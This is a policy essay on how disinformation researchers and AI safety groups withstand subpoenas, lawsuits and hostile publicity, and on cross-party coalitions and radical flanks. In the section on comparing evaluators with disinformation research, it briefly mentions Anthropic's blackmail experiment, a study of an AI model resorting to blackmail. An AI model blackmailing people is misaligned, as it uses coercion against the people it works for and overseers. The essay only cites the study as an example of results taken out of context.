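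## How research groups withstand subpoenas, lawsuits and hostile publicity

Politicians can't close an independent research group as easily as a government office, but its opponents can make the work so expensive and unpleasant that the university or charity behind it gives up. The best-documented American case involves researchers who tracked rumours about the 2020 election. An activist misused a number from their report, commentators spread it, and members of Congress and a conservative legal group acted on it. The researchers won in court in 2026, two years after Stanford ended their election work.

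### What the Election Integrity Partnership did

Four organizations formed the Election Integrity Partnership in the summer of 2020: the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. They looked for posts that misled people about how to vote or claimed without evidence that the election was rigged. Their analysts, mostly Stanford undergraduates, opened a file called a ticket for each rumour. Election officials, civil society groups and a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda sent in tips. The partnership invited the Democratic and Republican national committees to do the same.

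When a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the analysts sometimes reported it to the company. Renée DiResta, who helped lead the partnership and was later sued over it, gives the totals in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026). The partnership handled 639 tickets. Platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the web addresses it reported, labelled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning in front of 1%.

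After the election, the researchers also counted about 22 million tweets that had mentioned the rumours. They had identified only 2,890 tweets, about one in 7,600, as possible violations of Twitter's rules, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media* (2023). If Twitter removed the same share of those as the platforms did overall, it took down fewer than 400.

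### From a table to a subpoena

In late 2022 Mike Benz, who had worked at the State Department for about two months, claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. He published the claim through the Foundation for Freedom Online, which now criticizes AI safety organizations. Writers working on the "Twitter Files", internal documents that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter, repeated his allegations, and Musk spread them to millions of followers.

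Witnesses put the 22 million figure into the congressional record in March 2023. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded the researchers' correspondence with the government and technology companies, and subpoenas followed. The committee also sought information about students and published their names, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*.

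In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stanford, DiResta and others on behalf of Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against Covid-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. The suit alleged that the defendants had conspired with the federal government to run a mass-surveillance and censorship programme. Platformer counted three lawsuits, including this one, that accused the observatory or its researchers of colluding with the government. Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence.

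The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse, and other members of the eight-person team were told to look for jobs elsewhere. The observatory had also struggled to raise money, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its child safety work, journal and conference would continue. The university did not blame the attacks for the changes, but DiResta says the attacks cost her her job.

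Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the America First Legal case on 1 July 2026. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, Hines's content had turned up in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked out of scope. Nineteen tickets included material from The Gateway Pundit, and the partnership had reported some of it to platforms. But Doughty agreed there was no evidence that the researchers had coerced a platform into censoring either plaintiff, according to DiResta's *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). In November three appeals judges, appointed by Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, upheld the dismissal of Hines's claim, as DiResta reported in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026).

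Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) points out that Doughty is a Trump appointee. In a related case in 2023, he wrote that the allegations, if true, involved the "most massive attack against free speech" in American history. His ruling against the censorship theory runs contrary to his apparent sympathies, so conservatives have good reason to take it seriously. DiResta complains that few of them will have heard of it, because news organizations treat the dismissal of a lawsuit as a non-story.

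### The critics' argument about closeness to government

Critics object that officials who could not lawfully police Americans' speech passed the job to universities. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, released documents that she said showed "censorship-by-proxy". Her main example was a ticket about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees before the 2020 election. The State Department analyst who sent the tip wrote that possible links to "U.S. persons" kept them from investigating further.

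DiResta replies that the analyst was looking for foreign propaganda and reported three days later that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had spread the story. The office sent only 15 of the partnership's tickets. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or a proxy for one, and the partnership ignored six. These numbers make a large government censorship operation implausible, but they don't fully resolve the objection to the arrangement, because an official did pass on domestic political material that the official's office couldn't investigate.

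The Democratic National Committee also sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged people to lobby for an end to the Covid-19 emergency. The analyst was right to reject that post, but a conservative could fairly ask why a party was sending a citizen's political post to a university project. DiResta says that most of the false claims about the election came from Trump and his circle. If so, even impartial analysts would have reported mostly Trump supporters, who would then have seen them as opponents.

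The observatory also overstated its defence. In March 2023 it said the partnership had not recommended what platforms should do about posts. In 2026 the appeal judges found that participants had sometimes made such recommendations. The discrepancy did not affect the outcome of the case, but it gave critics a reason to doubt the observatory's other denials.

### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had separately sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. In July 2023 Doughty barred much of the federal government from communicating with platforms about protected speech. The Supreme Court overturned his order 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024.

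The majority ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials had probably caused platforms to restrict their posts or would probably do so again. Platforms had their own rules and reasons for removing posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment or whether private researchers may report posts to platforms. According to the Louisiana Attorney General, the three dissenting justices thought the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

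The Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. For ten years, the settlement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening platforms to make them suppress protected speech, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. It covers only the plaintiffs' accounts. Officials may still give platforms information or call a post wrong if they don't threaten punishment, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Because the administration already agreed with the plaintiffs, the settlement is weak evidence that its predecessor broke the law. Researchers who say the Supreme Court found no censorship also overstate the ruling.

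### Why the Washington center carried on

The University of Washington's center belonged to the same partnership and faced many of the same attacks. Its faculty director, Kate Starbird, told GeekWire in June 2024 that about 20 researchers were working on rumours and disinformation and would keep publishing quick findings during that year's election.

Stanford could shrink the observatory by letting staff contracts expire, but Starbird was a tenured professor whom the University of Washington could not easily dismiss. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) draws on interviews with researchers and funders, and reports that private foundations withstood the pressure better than the institutions that housed the research. Some academics withheld finished work after their universities said they might be unable to cover legal costs.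 DiResta is on the board of the site that published Jackson's article, though she had no part in the article.

Money may have mattered as well. The Washington center had started with $5 million from the Knight Foundation, while the observatory was having trouble finding donors. The two centers did similar election work, so their missions don't explain the different outcomes. But mission did affect which research Stanford kept. It continued its work on child safety and dropped its election work.

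The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and the Stanford Internet Observatory published rebuttals within a day of each other in March 2023. Starbird, at Washington, kept answering critics in public. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford center, says Stanford paid for lawyers but would not argue its case to the public. Two universities are too few to show which difference between them mattered most. Luck also played a part, since Starbird told the House committee that she would have left the field if she'd had children.

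Groups outside universities are not necessarily safe either. Jackson reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate survived a lawsuit from Musk's company X and may have gained publicity from it. But Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, laid off about a dozen staff after lawsuits by Musk and Republican state attorneys general.

### Did silence make the accusations stick?

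In a 2024 Salt Lake Tribune essay, *I study disinformation. This election will be grim*, DiResta wrote that universities often stayed silent and let false claims "ossify". Lawyers gave them reasons to keep quiet. She says Judge Doughty made up a quotation that his 2023 opinion attributed to her, but she could not publicly correct him as she wanted to because he was also hearing the case against her.

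In March 2023 the observatory did issue a statement plainly denying the claim about 22 million tweets, but people kept repeating it. In August 2026 Rogers made a similar mistake with another figure from the same report, a count of 475,581 tweets about the leaked video calls. The observatory's statement came months after Benz first made his claim. A faster reply might have worked better, but no one has tested that. Berinsky's experiments on the "death panel" rumour suggest that repeating a false claim to deny it can strengthen it.

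A reply can still be worthwhile if it reaches the few people who decide whether the research continues, such as a university president or a donor. If they hear that a project censored 22 million tweets, they need the correct number the same day.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

AI safety groups also came under legal pressure in 2025, from OpenAI. Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit. Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. It was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill requiring large AI companies to be more open about safety. In early August, OpenAI sent separate subpoenas to Encode and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that at least seven non-profits received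 subpoenas.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Several asked about Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others asked for every funder's name, the amount and date of each gift, and all documents and communications about SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Musk was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step, said that lawyers usually negotiate broad requests down, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

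Kwon was replying to a post in which Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Encode objected to handing over private messages, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but OpenAI asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with some of the subpoena recipients, pointed out that the Midas Project and two other recipients had filed no brief in the Musk case.

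OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, since it had accused him in court of harassing it, but that reason doesn't cover a request for every document about a state bill. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ruled in late August that OpenAI's questions about Musk's bid for the company and Meta's role in it would have to wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas. He said he might be risking his career by doing so, which makes his criticism strong evidence that the complaint was reasonable.

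SB 53 became law, and Encode later helped organize the July 2026 letter calling for slower AI development. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena.

### The comparison with disinformation research

The Foundation for Freedom Online now compares AI safety with disinformation research. It describes both as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use government ties, friendly companies and press coverage to become overseers of a technology. It names METR, partly because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

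Like some AI evaluators, the Election Integrity Partnership called itself non-partisan, exchanged information with officials and had a private channel to technology companies. But the partnership reported posts by members of the public to platforms, which removed some of them. An evaluator such as METR tests companies' products, usually with their consent, and this doesn't lead to anyone's posts being removed. The difference would be smaller if evaluators began grading models on whether their answers about elections or vaccines were acceptable. A group that studies loss of control can avoid much of this criticism by leaving such grading to others, and should say on its website that it doesn't do this work.

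Evaluators should also expect people to take their results out of context, as many did with Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The partnership published its small numbers in the same report as its large ones. That didn't stop Benz from taking its results out of context, but it gave reporters and judges the facts they needed to check his claims.

### Preparations with some evidence behind them

Careful record-keeping is the defense with the best evidence behind it. The appeal judges cited the analyst's note that Hines's posts were out of scope, and the partnership's logs showed that platforms had usually ignored its reports. But the same records gave the House committee material to quote against the researchers, so staff should write every entry as if an opponent will quote it publicly. An evaluator could log each request from a company or an official and the reason for accepting or refusing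 it. It should also decide in advance how long to keep messages, because deleting them after a legal threat can be a crime.

Evaluators could go further than the partnership did and publish any tip or request from a government within a fixed time, unless doing so would compromise security. Critics who oppose all contact with government would still object, but they would have little left to expose.

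Legal help is most useful before a lawsuit. Foundations set up a legal fund for disinformation researchers, administered by the Miami Foundation with advice from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Most researchers who contacted the fund wanted advice about threats, and it gave free representation to the smaller number who had been sued. AI safety funders could pay for a similar service and open it to groups they don't otherwise support. Johnston's trouble with insurers is a reason for groups to buy insurance early.

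A lawyer can also tell a small group which demands it may resist. In a federal civil case, a company's lawyers can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but if the recipient objects in writing, the company has to ask a court to enforce it. Groups may invoke the First Amendment to keep their associations private. In 2021 the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation won a Supreme Court ruling that California could not require charities to report their major donors to the state. AI safety groups can cite that ruling and still publish their funders' names, which would leave an opponent with less to demand.

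Resisting a congressional subpoena is harder, because refusal can lead to prosecution for contempt and courts rarely intervene. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Republican committee chairs will lose their subpoena power for at least two years. Republican state attorneys general can still investigate, and a Democratic committee looking into Anthropic might also want METR's messages.

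Groups inside a university should ask it to promise in writing, before any attack, to pay legal costs and keep staff employed while a case continues. Stanford paid the lawyers, but the observatory's staff had no job protection. Students and junior staff need a separate promise, since the committee's demands extended to undergraduates.

The evidence for any communications plan is weaker. A group could prepare a short factual reply to the accusations it expects and choose a spokesperson who is unlikely to become a defendant, such as a board member. Someone who knows the records should check every denial before release. The observatory would have done better to say "We rarely recommended removing a post, and here is each time we did" than to issue a flat denial.

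## Coalitions across party lines, and the effect of radical allies

A research group under attack is safer when people in both parties will defend it. Support from both sides can also make a claim more believable, because people who disagree about nearly everything else are unlikely to share a bias. But allies have their own enemies and demands, and some use tactics that embarrass the cause's other supporters.

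### Agreeing on one thing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 1995 that people can often agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Coalitions of political opponents depend on this. They make a single demand, each member argues for it in terms its own supporters accept, and members avoid subjects that would divide them.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a less flattering kind of coalition in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold more when the shops were shut. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, comparing people who fear AI to the Baptists and companies that would gain from regulation to the bootleggers. Critics of AI safety groups made the same complaint in 2026, but a law can still be good even if some companies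 profit from it.

### The American AIDS programme

The coalition behind the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is probably the most successful American example. George W. Bush proposed the program in January 2003, at $15 billion over five years. He said more than four million Africans needed AIDS drugs immediately and only about 50,000 were getting them. Evangelical leaders such as Franklin Graham spoke of a Christian duty to the sick, and global health campaigners spoke of justice for poor countries. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who had fought AIDS spending for years, said in 2002 that he was ashamed of having done so little.

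The coalition bargained over the subjects it couldn't avoid. The 2003 law set aside a third of the prevention money for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage, and let religious charities refuse to hand out condoms. Many public health experts thought the abstinence rule wasted money, but accepted it because the drugs would reach patients either way. Congress dropped the fixed share in 2008.

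The State Department credits the programme with saving about 26 million lives, an estimate that depends on a model of what would have happened without it. In 2009 Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya compared the African countries that received the most help with other African countries, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 1.2 million deaths by 2007. Bhattacharya later became Trump's director of the National Institutes of Health. Congress renewed the programme three times with support from both parties.

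The agreement broke down in 2023. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Biden administration of using the programme to promote abortion. Chris Smith, the Republican congressman who had sponsored the previous renewal, made the same charge and wanted to exclude groups that provided or promoted abortion with their own money. American law already barred foreign aid from paying for abortions, and the programme's defenders said the programme paid for none. An anti-abortion group warned members of Congress that it would count it against them if they voted for renewal without new restrictions. The law authorizing the programme lapsed that September, and Congress later extended it for only one year.

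In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration told Congress that four nurses in Mozambique paid by PEPFAR, the US global HIV programme, had performed 21 abortions. That is a tiny number for a programme treating about 20 million people, but it meant PEPFAR's defenders had been wrong to flatly deny that it funded abortions.

Trump froze foreign aid the same month. Kent (2026), in *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*, describes a Tanzanian paediatrician who was introducing new treatments for children with HIV when a caller told her to stop work. Some of the coalition survived, and in July 2025 Republican senators, including Susan Collins, got a $400 million cut to the programme removed from a package of spending cuts.

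The coalition could still win votes on the budget, but it couldn't make the administration spend the money. In July 2026, 120 Centers for Disease Control awards for HIV work were due to expire within months and had no concrete replacement (Kent 2026, *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty*). When the fiscal year ended that autumn, billions of dollars that Congress had approved for foreign aid were still in question (Hull 2026, in *Global Health Watch*). The State Department now plans five-year agreements under which each country pays a growing share of its own costs, and large international charities are no longer the default way to deliver services (Smart, *After US aid upheaval*).

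The coalition behind PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS abroad, stayed silent on abortion for twenty years because each side believed the other was not using the programme to gain ground on the issue. Anti-abortion groups stopped believing this before anyone had found that nurses funded by the programme in Mozambique had performed abortions. A coalition on AI would face the same problem if, say, conservatives suspected that safety tests were also being used to judge whether a model's political answers were acceptable.

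### The climate deal that died in the Senate

The US Climate Action Partnership also brought together unlikely allies. Ten companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP's American arm, founded it in January 2007 with four environmental groups. The companies wanted predictable rules and a say in writing them, and the environmentalists wanted a legal limit on emissions. They agreed on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to pollute.

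The House drew on the partnership's plan for a bill that passed 219 to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republican votes. The bill would have initially given away most of the permits to win over power companies and other industries. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican senator negotiating a Senate version, withdrew in April, and Democratic leaders gave up in July without holding a vote.

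Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy in a 2013 report. She argued that the environmental groups had bargained with executives and senators and spent heavily on polling and adverts, but had few organized supporters who could put pressure on members of Congress in their home states. Republicans did face pressure from Tea Party activists and conservative donors, who could back a rival in the next primary. Skocpol contrasted this with health care reform, which had a network of campaigners in most states and passed in March 2010. She suggested that the next climate bill should pay the permit revenue to every citizen, so that ordinary voters would have a reason to defend it.

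Joe Romm, who wrote a widely read climate blog, replied that Skocpol had put too little blame on Barack Obama, who put health care first and did little to promote the climate bill. Others pointed to the Senate's 60-vote rule and to unemployment of nearly 10%. The health care comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Democrats passed health reform without any Republican votes, but their senators from coal states opposed the climate bill, and a better network in other states might not have won them over. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying cut the climate bill's chances from 55% to 42%.

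Skocpol seems right that a company can join a coalition to influence a law and leave when the law looks unlikely to pass, whereas a union or a church has members who will still care about the subject next year. An AI bill that relied on Anthropic and OpenAI could lose their support in the same way. Sam Altman backed a slowdown in September 2026, but he is not obliged to back one when a bill reaches the Senate.

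### Who might join a coalition on AI

Kate Gage's guide to AI politics divides the people involved into six factions. Gage notes that only some of the factions spend money on elections, and that the usual labels "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hide the differences between them.

| Faction | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Regulation will protect big companies and help China |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe |
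| AI Ethics | AI already harms people, for example through bias and surveillance |
| AI Populists | A few rich companies control the technology |
| MAGA Populists | Big technology companies threaten families, workers and towns |
| Pragmatists | Writing a workable law |

Only one of these factions puts catastrophe first, but most of them distrust the AI companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangers from powerful technology, used this distrust to gather unusually varied support for a one-sentence statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national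 security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a priest who had advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people signed within days.

The list showed that worry about superintelligence wasn't confined to one party. It is weaker evidence that the worry is justified, because a prince and a broadcaster know no more about AI than most people. Bannon's signature was the surprising one, but Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* quotes a prominent Trump supporter who called him "nobody". The statement also didn't settle the hard questions, such as who would decide that scientists agreed. PEPFAR's supporters had to settle their differences in a law and then fund the result, while signing a statement requires very little of the signers.

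A broader declaration followed in 2026, calling for humans to stay in charge and for AI companies to be held accountable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader endorsed it, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. Many of the signatories don't share the fear of extinction, and they could sign without endorsing it.

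These allies have different reasons for joining. Unions worry about jobs, and parents' groups worry about what chatbots say to children. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, urged him in a 2025 letter not to let AI escape human control. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley has made opposition to AI part of his political identity, and Governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox have voiced concerns about families and local communities, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

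Some possible allies will refuse to join a coalition for AI safety. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Chen urges people who care about AI's present harms to avoid the "AI safety" banner, which could create a technical bureaucracy that never questions how companies collect data. Chen works for Data & Society, a research institute that Gage would probably place in the AI Ethics faction. A group like that might still support a law on independent audits if nobody asked it to campaign under the name of AI safety.

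### What the allies cost

So far the allies have been best at blocking legislation. They helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Leicht argues that the same alliance cannot easily make a deal like the one in Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's draft bill. Child safety groups, unions and populists want strong state laws on many subjects, so most would not trade those laws for narrow federal rules on the most advanced models. An AI safety group that needs these allies may have to oppose a bill that would serve its own aims.

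Whether this is a bad bargain depends on the alternatives. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature will have to include something conservatives want, and a group that has spent a year attacking federal pre-emption of state laws will find that hard to offer. But the group would probably have had no influence over the bill without its allies. It could make the choice easier by telling them early which compromises it would accept.

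This is one reason Leicht wants many separate organizations, each speaking to a different camp. He imagines a Republican who would listen to a donor worried about AI only if the donor had no roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist who would avoid any group linked to an AI company. PEPFAR worked in a similar way. Franklin Graham was an evangelical leader long before he spoke about AIDS, so he didn't need a new organization to reach evangelicals.

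Humans First, the campaign that grew out of talks with the Center for AI Safety, shows how hard it is to create such a messenger. It says it represents Trump's base, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. It also has a head of "left coalition", Alex McCoy, so a conservative who looks it up will find that it appeals to the left too. An existing church network or police union that takes up AI would be harder to dismiss, but also harder for AI safety groups to steer.

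### What radical groups do to moderate ones

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme aims or tactics than the rest. The sociologist Herbert Haines argued in 1984 that it can help moderates. He found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as radical Black organizations became more prominent in the 1960s. A radical flank can also harm moderates if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

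*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the second, on climate change, people read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The researchers separately varied whether the group held peaceful marches or attacked company property and employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning.

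Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 when the radical group used violent tactics, and 69 when it marched peacefully. People were also a little more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. The first experiment, on animal rights, found a similar effect, and in both experiments the gain was small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group's tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, but its demands made almost no difference. Republicans and Democrats reacted in the same way.

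The radicals themselves lost support, and Simpson and colleagues were cautious about what their results meant for moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. The moderate group also had no visible connection to the radical one. If opponents persuade the public that the two are one group, the researchers expect the benefit to moderates to shrink and perhaps turn into harm.

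In November 2022, activists from the British campaign Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries over London's M25 motorway and stopping traffic, which allowed researchers to test the effect of radical allies outside the laboratory. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The share supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

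A United Nations climate summit at the same time may explain the overall rise. It is a weaker explanation for why support grew most among people who had learned about Just Stop Oil, since their support for climate policies did not also grow. But the study did not randomly assign people to notice the protests, and the survey asked about both groups together. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, also reported signs that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who were already sceptical.

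The largest experiment found that reading about extreme protest tactics did not increase people's support for a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested 8,001 French people, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists, wanted to join the climate movement, or backed policies such as a carbon tax.

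Other studies reached different conclusions about how far the damage spreads. In six earlier experiments, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), a researcher who tested Australian students and a British sample says extreme protests hurt the activists but not the wider movement. Joly likewise found that people disliked protests that obstructed others, but supported the activists' goals as much as before.

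Extreme tactics reliably reduce support for the people who use them. Any benefit to moderates is small and may depend on people seeing the two groups side by side. The harm is most likely among people who already doubt the cause. None of these studies measured whether people believed a moderate group's findings. An evaluator that gained a few points of support because protesters made it look reasonable might still lose credibility with a senator who thinks the evaluator and the protesters work together.

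### PauseAI and the attack on Altman's home

PauseAI's demand for a halt is radical, but its tactics are moderate. In early 2026 it organized a London march with the group Pull the Plug that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands hardly affected a moderate group, so PauseAI's demand is unlikely to do evaluators much harm. Individual protesters have used more radical tactics. The 2026 study *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* includes Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike against Anthropic, which put only Reichstadter at risk.

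On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers".

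Lehane's reply tied a whole field to one man's alleged crime, which is the kind of response Simpson and colleagues warned about. Moderates can reduce this risk by keeping separate from radicals before anything happens. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. The center could have avoided the episode by checking his podcast before hiring him.

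PauseAI can't control who joins a public chat server, but it can remove people who talk about violence and report threats. Critics can fairly ask whether warnings that everyone will die encourage attacks, since a person who believes them literally might think almost any act justified. Transformer's article argues that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the same kind of violence against oil executives, and that organized politics gives angry people something better to do. That is a reasonable reply, though climate campaigners rarely say that a few named companies are about to kill everyone.

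### Should AI safety groups build a mass movement?

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) argues that the field has two assets, expert credibility and genuine public support for regulation, and that a manufactured movement would endanger both. If funders recruited protesters, politicians would treat even spontaneous complaints as paid for. Leicht thought the Senate defeated the ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was real. A movement's worst moments would also hurt the reputations of research groups, particularly if the same donors funded both.

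Leicht also doubted that a movement could stay useful, because the right policies for AI change as the technology does, whereas supporters of Brexit had one fixed goal. A campaign built around halting models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, would now be out of date. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. He expected anger about jobs, the environment and big companies to take over the movement.

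Events have supported some of this. Critics called Humans First a front, and Lehane used the Altman attack much as Leicht had predicted. But the demand for outside audits has lasted better than Leicht expected. Amodei's proposals and Trump's accord both included it, and it doesn't depend on how large a model is.

One argument for seeking wider support is that the protests are weak. Transformer reported that a march outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which does marketing for AI safety, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. McCoy says that Congress will pass something on AI regardless, and that the organized groups who turn up will shape it. He and Sherman want AI safety groups to start with jobs, children and data centres, because people already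 care about those issues. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests going to unions, churches and town halls to talk about the concentration of power.

Skocpol's account of the climate bill supports McCoy more than Leicht, because the climate partnership had experts and executives but too few voters. However, she recommended organizations with members and local leaders in many states, and a crowd assembled by a funder is not such an organization. Leicht proposes narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright or workers concerned about their jobs. His example is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organization with work on laws against AI-generated child abuse images.

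The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on whether these groups should present themselves as parts of one AI safety movement. Leicht has the better argument here, because a union that campaigns on jobs keeps its credibility with its own members, and their anger can't discredit a METR test result. McCoy's warning still applies to the policy institutes, because other people will write the law if the institutes stay out of every coalition to protect their reputation.

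An institute could join a coalition for one named bill, publish the terms and who is paying, and leave when the vote is over. An evaluator has less reason to join even a coalition this limited, because it can send its results to every member and to the coalition's opponents on the same day.
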